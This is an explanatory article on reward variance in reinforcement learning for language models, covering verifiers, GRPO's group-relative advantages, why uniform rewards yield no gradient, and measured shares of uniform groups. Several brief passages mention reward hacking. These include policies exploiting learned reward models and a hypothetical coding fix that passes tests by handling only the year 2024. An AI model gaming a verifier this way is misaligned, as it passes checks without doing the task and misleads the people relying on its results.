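# Reward variance in reinforcement learning environments for language models: how uniform outcomes and verifier errors remove the training signal

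## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and how does a language model learn from one?

A reinforcement learning environment for a language model consists of a set of tasks, any files and tools they need, and a verifier, which is a program or a second model that scores the first model's attempts. In training, the model attempts the tasks many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked examples, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply a good solution. The model has to produce one itself, and the verifier has to score it higher than the bad ones.

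AI companies now spend heavily on environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for an early 2026 post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

The word "environment" has no settled definition. Barber and Denain use it for the actions available to the model and the files or simulated applications that determine what those actions do, and they count the scoring program as part of each task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which the environment supplies the fixed rules of a world and a task adds a goal and a reward. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly, defining an environment as an input template, a program that generates problems and a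 verifier. The broader definition is more useful for questions about reward, because a fault in any of the parts can spoil the score.

### One coding task, from prompt to reward

A bug-fixing task might use a repository of Python code in which a function miscounts the days between two dates in leap years. The task consists of a prompt asking for a fix, a copy of the repository with the bug, a terminal in which the model can read files, edit them and run commands, and a suite of unit tests. A unit test is a short program that calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Barber and Denain give bug-fixing of this kind as their first example of an environment, and liken it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. The benchmark's test suites include tests that fail before the fix and should pass afterwards, and tests that already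 pass and should still pass, so a fix that breaks something else earns no credit.

The model being trained is called the policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over everything it might write. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same bug usually differ. The model may correct the leap-year rule in one attempt, but misread the function and change the wrong line in another.

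A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *ARISE* (2026) describes it as an alternating sequence of actions and observations. The model issues a command, the environment returns the output, and the model chooses its next command based on the whole history so far, until the attempt ends. For most mathematics problems the sequence has a single step, because the model reasons its way to an answer without tools. When the model does use tools, it works with partial information. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) model this with a hidden state that the agent can observe only in part, in their survey of such environments, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. In the coding task, the state includes every file on the disk, but the model sees only what its commands print.

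When the rollout ends, the verifier runs the test suite and returns a reward, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This reward is the only feedback, and it doesn't identify which command helped or which edit made things worse.

The training program then restores the repository to its faulty version and samples another rollout from the same policy on the same task. It repeats this until it has a group of rollouts, commonly 8 or 16 in all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the repeated answers as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about the prompt. Barber and Denain point out that reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ enough to compare, whereas supervised fine-tuning can use one good attempt. After the rollouts receive their rewards, the algorithm updates the weights, and the loop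 starts again with a slightly different policy.

### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer from the model's text, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals a reference answer. It may compare strings, allow a numerical tolerance, or use algebra software to check that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal. An execution-based verifier runs the response. Examples include unit tests and proof checkers such as Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules.

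Some verifiers need no reference answer. A Sudoku puzzle may have many valid solutions, so the verifier that Zeng and colleagues built checks the rows, columns and subgrids against the rules and ignores how the model reached its solution. For problems of this type, checking a solution can take far less computation than finding one, so an environment can pose puzzles that its designer cannot solve quickly. Verifiers for agents that operate graphical interfaces often inspect the state of the software after the attempt. In *UI-Mate* (2026), each task fixes a starting state and a reference end state, and its verifier must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the end state.

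When no rule or test captures the goal, the verifier may be a judging model, which is a language model that compares the response with a reference answer or a list of criteria. This extends training to tasks such as essays and medical advice, but the reward then depends on another model's judgment instead of a fixed rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because its researchers had seen policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes computing power. They did use reward models for general requests, which had no rule to check against, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

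Rewards can also give partial credit. The DeepSeek team added a second reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, and gave it the same weight as the reward for accuracy. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which the model diagnoses broken training runs and a program checks several objectives separately, so most scores fall between 0.5 and 1. However, a reward of 0 or 1 is more common and easier to reason about.

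Any of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong rollout that the verifier rewards. If the leap-year tests use only the year 2024, a model could add a line that handles only that year and pass. A false negative is a correct rollout that the verifier rejects. For example, the model might repair the function properly but fail a test that requires an error message with exact wording that wasn't in the prompt. Whether a rollout counts as correct depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but a success if only the answer mattered.

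### Where the method came from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the earlier standard for language models, the score came from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In February 2024, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a very common update rule in this kind of training, but its scores still came from a learned reward model. That November, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave RLVR its name in *Tülu 3*, an openly published training recipe, and credited earlier projects with similar ideas. They trained on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts, with a reward of 10 for a verified response and 0 for anything else, and used an older update rule, proximal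 policy optimization (PPO). In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards. Its first model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought that almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to then might have been influenced by *DeepSeek-R1*.

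Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. Environments have since spread to work that involves tools. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported strong growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, often inside imitations of commercial software. Li and colleagues count eight domains in their survey, including graphical interfaces, games and online research. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) deals with agents for Atlassian's workplace software. Its verifier checks the order of the model's calls to the software and the values inside them, rather than a final number.

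### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 is more informative on a task that the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward on that task. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the baseline. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, weighting each rollout by the size of its advantage.

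PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. That doubles up on memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the value model has to make a prediction at every token while the score usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO does without the second network. It uses the mean reward of the group as the baseline, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

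Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ = √[(1/G) Σⱼ (rⱼ − μ)²] is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the leap-year bug and two pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the six failures 0.25 below it. Squaring these distances and adding them up gives 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by eight gives the variance, 0.1875, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.433. So each successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones sum to zero.

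The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight per rollout. With one success in eight rollouts, the advantages would be +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. With seven successes, they would be +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the lone failure.

GRPO then applies each rollout's advantage to every token in it. Both successful repairs become more probable, including any pointless commands they contain, and the failures become less probable, including their sensible parts. Over many groups, the useless tokens should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel. GRPO limits each update in two ways. Clipping stops a rollout from contributing once its probability has moved beyond a set ratio in the direction of its advantage, and the KL penalty penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. In *DeepSeek-R1*,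 each training step covered 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, 512 in all, and the run for its first model lasted 10,400 steps.

If all eight attempts in the example fail instead, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so each reward equals the baseline. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula 0/0, an undefined value. Programmers deal with this in one of two ways. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the practice of setting every advantage in such a group to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the formula with a small constant added to the denominator, so that the division yields zero. Either way, the eight rollouts don't push the model in any direction.

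If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is again zero. This is perhaps the less intuitive case, since the policy did the task correctly eight times and the update does nothing to reinforce it. Raising the reward for success to 10 would not help, because the mean would also rise to 10.

A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward is a uniform group, and a group with at least two different rewards is a mixed group. Uniform groups have three causes. The task may be too hard for the current policy, so every attempt fails, or too easy, so every attempt succeeds. The verifier may also give the same reward to rollouts that deserved different ones.

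## Why does a model learn nothing when every attempt earns the same reward?

GRPO's formula gives every rollout in a group with identical rewards an advantage of zero. The underlying result applies to all policy gradient methods, including PPO, because it follows from the quantity they all estimate.

### The gradient of a constant reward

For one task, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces rollout y, and let r(y) be the reward that the verifier gives it. Training tries to raise the expected reward V = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over every rollout the policy could produce. The model's weights affect the probabilities but not the rewards. So the gradient of V, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises V fastest, is

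∇V = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

No computer can sum over every possible text, so algorithms rewrite this as an average over samples. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which means that π(y) ∇ log π(y) can take the place of ∇π(y):

∇V = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)]

Here E is the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. The vector ∇ log π(y) points in the direction that makes rollout y more probable. An algorithm can therefore sample a few rollouts, multiply each one's direction by its reward, and average the results.

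Now suppose that every rollout earns the same reward c. The constant comes out of the sum, and what remains is the gradient of the total probability:

∇V = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇ Σ π(y) = c ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change to the weights can make every rollout more probable at once.

Language models turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax, so the gradient of V with respect to the logit of answer k is π(k) × (r(k) − V). For example, if a policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last is correct, V is 0.1 and the gradients are −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09. Training then moves probability from the two wrong answers to the right one. If all three answers earn the same reward, whether 1 or 0, V equals that reward and every gradient is zero.

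The identity also explains why an algorithm may subtract a baseline from the reward. Subtracting a baseline b that doesn't depend on the rollout adds −b ∇1 = 0 to the expected gradient, so it leaves the average update unchanged, and it can make individual updates less noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses this step to derive GRPO from the policy gradient. Without a baseline, each of eight successful rollouts would push up its own probability. If success were certain, these updates would average to zero over many groups, but any single group would move the policy in a random direction. With the group mean as the baseline, every group of eight successes gives an update of exactly zero. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which shrinks the average update to (G − 1)/G of its full size for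 a group of G rollouts, or 7/8 for a group of eight, but doesn't change its direction.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the gradient takes an especially simple form. Let d₁ be the average direction ∇ log π(y) over successful rollouts and d₀ the average over failed ones. A reward of 1 for success makes the gradient p d₁, where p is the pass rate. The average over all rollouts is zero, so p d₁ + (1 − p) d₀ = 0, and a little algebra gives

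∇V = p(1 − p)(d₁ − d₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It equals 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.0099 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The other factor is the difference between what successful and failed rollouts do. A task provides a training signal only if both factors are nonzero, so when the reward doesn't vary, the model learns nothing, however much the rollouts differ.

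*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation. The paper assumes that all rollouts with above-average rewards push the weights in roughly one direction and all the others push them in another. The size of the update is then proportional to √(s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of rollouts in the group that succeed. This expression equals 0.5 for four successes in eight, 0.33 for one in eight and zero for none. Real rollouts don't fall into two clusters, so these numbers are only a guide.

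### A bound for rewards that barely vary

Rewards are often nearly constant instead of exactly constant, particularly when a verifier gives partial credit. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient is then nearly zero too. For rewards between −1 and 1, and any model that produces its next-token probabilities through a softmax, they showed that

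‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the gradient vector. L is the number of tokens in the output, and it appears because the log-probability of a rollout is a sum with one term per token. The factor γ measures how sensitive the model is to its weights. It is the largest norm of the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each weight changes slightly. Neither L nor γ depends on the reward. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the reward over all the outputs the policy might write for this task.

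The proof splits the possible outputs by whether their reward lies within a threshold c of the mean. Subtracting the mean from every reward doesn't change the gradient, and leaves rewards of at most c in size for outputs within the threshold. Together, these outputs contribute at most 2Lγc. Outputs further from the mean could each contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their combined probability to σ²/c², and so their total contribution to 4Lγσ²/c². Setting c to σ^(2/3) turns the two limits into 2Lγσ^(2/3) and 4Lγσ^(2/3), which add up to the bound.

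The mean reward doesn't appear in the result. A policy that always earns 0.4 on a task gets zero gradient, just like one that always earns 0, even though a full solution would earn 1. A low score therefore doesn't imply a large gradient. The gradient depends on whether some of the policy's likely outputs score better than others, and better outputs that the policy almost never produces barely affect it.

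Varied text doesn't help the model learn if every attempt earns the same reward. Researchers already knew that the gradient of a softmax policy vanishes when the policy produces nearly the same output every time. Razin and colleagues point out that language models rarely behave like that, and that their own condition for a vanishing gradient is broader because it also covers different outputs that earn the same reward. Eight attempts at a bug may edit eight different functions, but if all eight fail the tests, the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

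The theorem gives a loose upper limit on the size of the gradient. For rewards of 0 or 1, when the pass rate p drops from 0.5 to 0.01, σ^(2/3) falls from 0.63 to 0.21, a factor of about three, while the exact factor p(1 − p) falls by a factor of 25. And because the theorem gives only an upper limit, a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

#### PPO and Adam

PPO maximizes a substitute for V that reuses rollouts from a slightly older copy of the policy and applies the same kind of clipping as GRPO. Razin and colleagues showed that the gap between PPO's gradient and ∇V is at most 12Lγ/δ times the distance between the two policies, where δ is the clipping limit and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. PPO refreshes the older copy at the start of each iteration, so the distance is then zero and the two gradients are equal. The policies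 usually stay close until the next refresh, so a small reward deviation leaves PPO with a small gradient too. They also proved a similar result for the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, doesn't correct for the weak contribution of tasks with nearly constant rewards. It rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradient, so it would help if all gradients were small. But it works on the gradient of a whole batch, after the training program has added together the contributions of many tasks. Suppose a task with varied rewards contributes 1 to the gradient of some weight, and a task with nearly constant rewards contributes 0.001. Adam rescales the total of 1.001, and the nearly constant task still accounts for about a thousandth of it. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation. The 2023 paper's experiments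 used Adam, and the problem remained.

#### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can avoid this problem because its training data supplies the correct answer. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001. With a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the answer's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log π for the correct answer, which gives a gradient of size 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. As the probability of the correct answer approaches 0, the reinforcement learning gradient shrinks toward 0 while the supervised gradient grows toward 1.

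Razin and colleagues analyzed how this affects training time in a simplified setting, a linear classifier with unrelated inputs and a very small learning rate. When the classifier gets an example wrong and rates all the incorrect labels as equally likely, the time reinforcement learning needs to correct it grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², while the time for supervised learning grows at most in proportion to ln(1/σ). A tenfold drop in σ therefore raises the lower limit for reinforcement learning about a hundredfold, but adds only a fixed amount to the upper limit for supervised learning. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

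### A uniform group does not imply a constant reward

The theorem concerns the spread of rewards over all the outputs the policy could produce. A training run samples only G rollouts per task, and their rewards can all be the same by chance. The GRPO update is zero whether the rewards have no spread at all or only happen to match in the sample, so the two cases are easy to confuse.

If the pass rate is exactly 0, every attempt fails, so the expected gradient is zero no matter how many attempts are sampled. At a pass rate of 0.05, the expected gradient isn't zero, but most groups of eight still contain no success. Extra sampling helps in this case because it will eventually produce a group that contains both a success and some failures.

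For rewards of 0 or 1 and independent rollouts, the chance of a uniform group is easy to calculate. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Both *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) and Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give this formula. It assumes a verifier without errors. If the verifier does make errors, the observed pass rate q replaces p, because GRPO only sees the rewards. The formula has the same value for p and 1 − p, so each row of this table covers a hard task and an equally lopsided easy one:

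| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
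| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With eight rollouts, a policy that solves a task half the time will almost always produce a mixed group. At a pass rate of 0.9, 43% of groups are uniform. Ellison and colleagues write that groups are "usually" uniform at a pass rate of 0.2 and G = 4, but the formula gives 41%, so most of these groups are mixed.

Larger groups always reduce the chance of uniform rewards, but they help least when uniform groups are most likely. For a hard task, doubling G roughly squares the probability of a uniform group, which lowers 0.168 to 0.028 but 0.923 only to 0.85. To make half of all groups mixed, a trainer would need about 69 rollouts per group at a pass rate of 0.01 and 693 at a pass rate of 0.001, and each added rollout takes as much compute to generate as any other.

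Part of the improvement from larger groups also comes from how groups are counted. On a task with a pass rate of 0.05, 16 rollouts have a 56% chance of being mixed as a single group, but split into two groups of eight they would yield 0.67 mixed groups on average. The successes are the same either way, and the larger group mainly gives each one more failures to be compared with.

An average can hide how unevenly the training signal is spread across groups. Ellison and colleagues calculate that the squared distances of the rewards from their group mean add up to (G − 1)p(1 − p) on average, where G is the number of attempts in a group and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. For G = 8 and p = 0.05 that is 0.33, but about two thirds of the groups contribute exactly zero and the remaining third supply all of it, so training on such a task proceeds in occasional jumps.

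A single uniform group is therefore weak evidence about the task. Eight attempts will all fail if the pass rate is 0, but they will also all fail 66% of the time at a pass rate of 0.05 and 17% of the time at 0.2. For this reason, when four out of four attempts fail, Ellison and colleagues estimate the pass rate at 0.1 rather than 0, using a standard correction that adds half a success and half a failure to the count.

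### What a different baseline changes

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of GRPO's advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined at 0/0, but removing the division would not restore the signal. Ellison and colleagues prove that any advantage of the form k × (reward − group mean) is zero in a uniform group, whatever finite number k the algorithm applies to the group. Variants of GRPO that drop the division set k to 1 and get the same zero. *Stable-MM-R1* notes that the advantages in a uniform group may become numerically unstable in some implementations, and dropping the division avoids this because the program never divides by a number close to zero.

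Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards matters in mixed groups, where it increases the weight of lopsided outcomes. Under the two-cluster approximation of Kim and colleagues, a group with one success in eight attempts produces an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split group. Without the division, it would be 44% as large.

A group can still change the weights when all its advantages are zero. *ExTra* (2026) points out that the KL penalty, if the trainer uses one, still applies to a group with uniform rewards. None of the resulting change comes from the reward.

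RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which also scores rollouts in groups, compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others. When all the rewards are equal, the difference is still zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes this kind of limitation to the way group methods build the baseline from responses generated at the same time instead of keeping an estimate from earlier in training.

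A baseline estimated from outside the group can give a nonzero advantage even when every attempt earns the same reward. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) writes the advantage as A = (R − b)/s, where R is the reward, b the baseline and s a scale. GRPO takes b and s from the current group. BV-Blend mixes in running averages from earlier rollouts on similar tasks, and gives that history more weight when it is less uncertain. PPO's value model also supplies a baseline from outside the group.

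Suppose that earlier rollouts on similar tasks succeeded 30% of the time, which gives a historical variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and that the blend gives equal weight to history and the current group. If all eight new rollouts fail, the blended baseline is 0.15 and the scale is √(0.5 × 0.21) = 0.32, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.46. The table compares this with the alternatives:

| Baseline | Advantage if all eight fail | Advantage if all eight succeed |
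|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 |
| Group mean, with or without division | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the other seven rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Value model that predicts 0.3, no division | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Equal blend of group and history | −0.46 | +1.08 |

It is reasonable for these updates to be nonzero. If a policy usually solves 30% of similar tasks, eight successes in a row are better than expected, so it makes sense to raise their probability. Eight failures are less useful. A negative advantage shifts probability from those rollouts to others, but nothing in the group identifies a better one. Because p d₁ + (1 − p) d₀ = 0, lowering the probability of a failed rollout on average moves the weights along d₁, the direction of success, by p/(1 − p) times the size of the advantage. At a pass rate of 0.05, that is about a nineteenth. The rest of the update is noise that cancels only over many rollouts.

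If the true pass rate is zero, an outside baseline doesn't help. The expected gradient of a constant reward is zero with any baseline, so a historical average of 0.3 would only push the policy in random directions until the average fell to zero. An outside baseline can recover information only when rewards do vary between attempts but a small sample happened to miss the variation.

### Accurate rewards that hardly vary

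These results mean that a reward can be correct without being useful. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this for learned reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, but the variance of the reward does, since it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs.

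The theoretical part shows that as the average reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to that average raised to the power −1/3. Low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. A further theorem covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for each possible output. It states that, for any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which progress is arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which the true reward rises quickly. To get the slow one, it is enough to rank every output correctly but give nearly the same score to all outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

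For the experiments they needed a known true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied the share of prompts for which the compared answers came from the policy itself. They then built a sixth by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured:

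| Reward | Variance for the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

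Each run trained the policy with RLOO for six passes over the prompts and was repeated three times. Training on the compressed reward, which was perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect models even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the true reward, while an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.94.

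The correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign for accuracy is little evidence about reward models in general, as the researchers acknowledge. Accuracy still matters over a longer run. With enough training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo any compression that shrank all the differences in a group by the same factor. The division can't help a uniform group, which has no differences to restore. Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, but the size of the effect could differ.

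The variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model is best for every policy, using an example with two good outputs and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to only one of the outputs. If a policy almost never produces the output that one reward model scores highly, its rewards from that model will be nearly constant, and it will make progress only with the other. They also tested the claim on several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, using four public reward models whose scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest increase in the true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the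 largest increase in the true reward.

Whether a fixed test suite gives varied rewards also depends on the model. Even flawless tests for the leap-year bug could give uniform rewards within each group of attempts, either because a weak model never finds the faulty line or because a strong one always repairs it.

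## How often are rewards uniform in practice, and what does it cost?

Both situations are common. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3-Base on about 40,000 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR-Preview collection, with eight rollouts per group. Over the first 200 steps, 66% of groups were uniform for the smallest model and 51% for the largest. They also sampled eight answers to each of 5,000 problems before any training, and included a fourth, larger model:

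| Model size (parameters) | Before training: all wrong | All correct | Mixed | Steps 0–200: all wrong | All correct | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74.2% | under 0.1% | 25.7% | 61.5% | 4.8% | 33.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 63.3% | under 0.1% | 36.7% | 47.4% | 8.6% | 44.0% |
| 4 billion | 49.5% | 0% | 50.5% | 30.1% | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 0.6% | 61.4% | – | – | – |

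Larger models start with fewer all-wrong groups, and training reduces the number further, but all-correct groups replace them. In the 4B model, all-wrong groups fell from 49.5% before training to 30.1% during it, while the share of mixed groups barely changed. Someone tracking only the mixed share would miss this shift from all-wrong to all-correct groups.

The average pass rate is also a poor guide to how many groups are uniform. Before training, the 4B model got an average of 1.16 out of eight answers right, a pass rate of 14.5%. If every problem had that pass rate, the formula would predict that 29% of groups are uniform. The measured share was 49.5%, because some problems are far harder than others.

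The verifier in these runs standardized the notation and then required an exact match with the reference answer, so some groups graded as all wrong may contain correct answers in an unexpected form.

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report how often all 16 rollouts for a problem were wrong, but not how often all were right. On average, all were wrong in 33.6% of groups for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 24.4% for the 7B model. The share given in the paper's introduction is above 35% for both runs, which doesn't match these averages.

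*TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that all-wrong groups made up more than half of all groups early in training and then declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout. The study trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Some of the all-wrong groups came from the limit on answer length, because the training aimed to shorten the models' reasoning and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens or fewer. Before training, the 1.5B model's answers averaged 4,619 tokens on MATH-500, a standard test set, and 12,303 on the 2024 AIME problems, so many attempts must have failed because they were cut off. After training, the MATH-500 answers averaged 836 tokens at about the same accuracy, so the fall in all-wrong groups probably reflects shorter answers as well as better mathematics.

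All of these shares come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to much larger models or to agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues did find that Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3 70B failed some problems on all eight attempts, but they measured this on benchmarks, not during training.

### What a uniform group costs

In the 4B run that Yoo and colleagues describe, generating rollouts in uniform groups wasted an estimated 35 of 86 GPU-hours. Each of the 200 steps sampled eight answers to each of 256 problems, or 2,048 rollouts, and an average of 1,049 of these fell in uniform groups. Over the whole run, that is about 210,000 of 409,600 rollouts. A step took 193.9 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. The weight update took 40.0 seconds, and the remaining 153.9 went mostly to generating rollouts. If rollouts in uniform groups take as long to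 generate as any others, they used 51.2% of that time, or 79 seconds per step.

The same calculation for the 0.6B model gives 26 GPU-hours out of 42. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the model's uniform groups were all-wrong and wrong answers tend to be longer. On the test benchmarks, the trained model used an average of 3,820 tokens for a wrong answer and 526 for a correct one.

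This estimate assumes that the training program drops uniform groups before the update, as it did in these runs. A program that keeps them also processes them in the update, which takes about three times as many operations as generating them. This ratio comes from the usual estimate, which Zhang and colleagues also use, that generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter and training on it takes about six.

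Dropping uniform groups leaves a smaller batch. Of the 256 problems in each step, an average of 125 produced a mixed group at 4B, and about 87 did at 0.6B. A trainer can sample more problems to make up the difference. Zhang and colleagues give the required increase as a factor of 1/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the share of all-wrong groups. For the 4B run this factor would be 1.43, but replacing the all-correct groups too raises it to 2.05. The 0.6B run would need nearly three times as many problems.

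If the trainer doesn't replace the missing groups, the updates become noisier. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent groups, so an update based on 125 mixed groups has about 1.4 times as much noise relative to its signal as one based on 256, and an update based on 87 has about 1.7 times as much.

Low-variance groups can also push the model in an unhelpful direction. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied training that combined the reward with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. They sorted tasks into six equal bins by reward variance and measured how much each bin contributed to the gradient. The contribution from the reward rose with the variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was the same in every bin. In the lowest bins, updates therefore came mainly from terms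 unrelated to success at the task. The gradient can still be large in these bins, so its size doesn't show whether the model is still learning from the reward.

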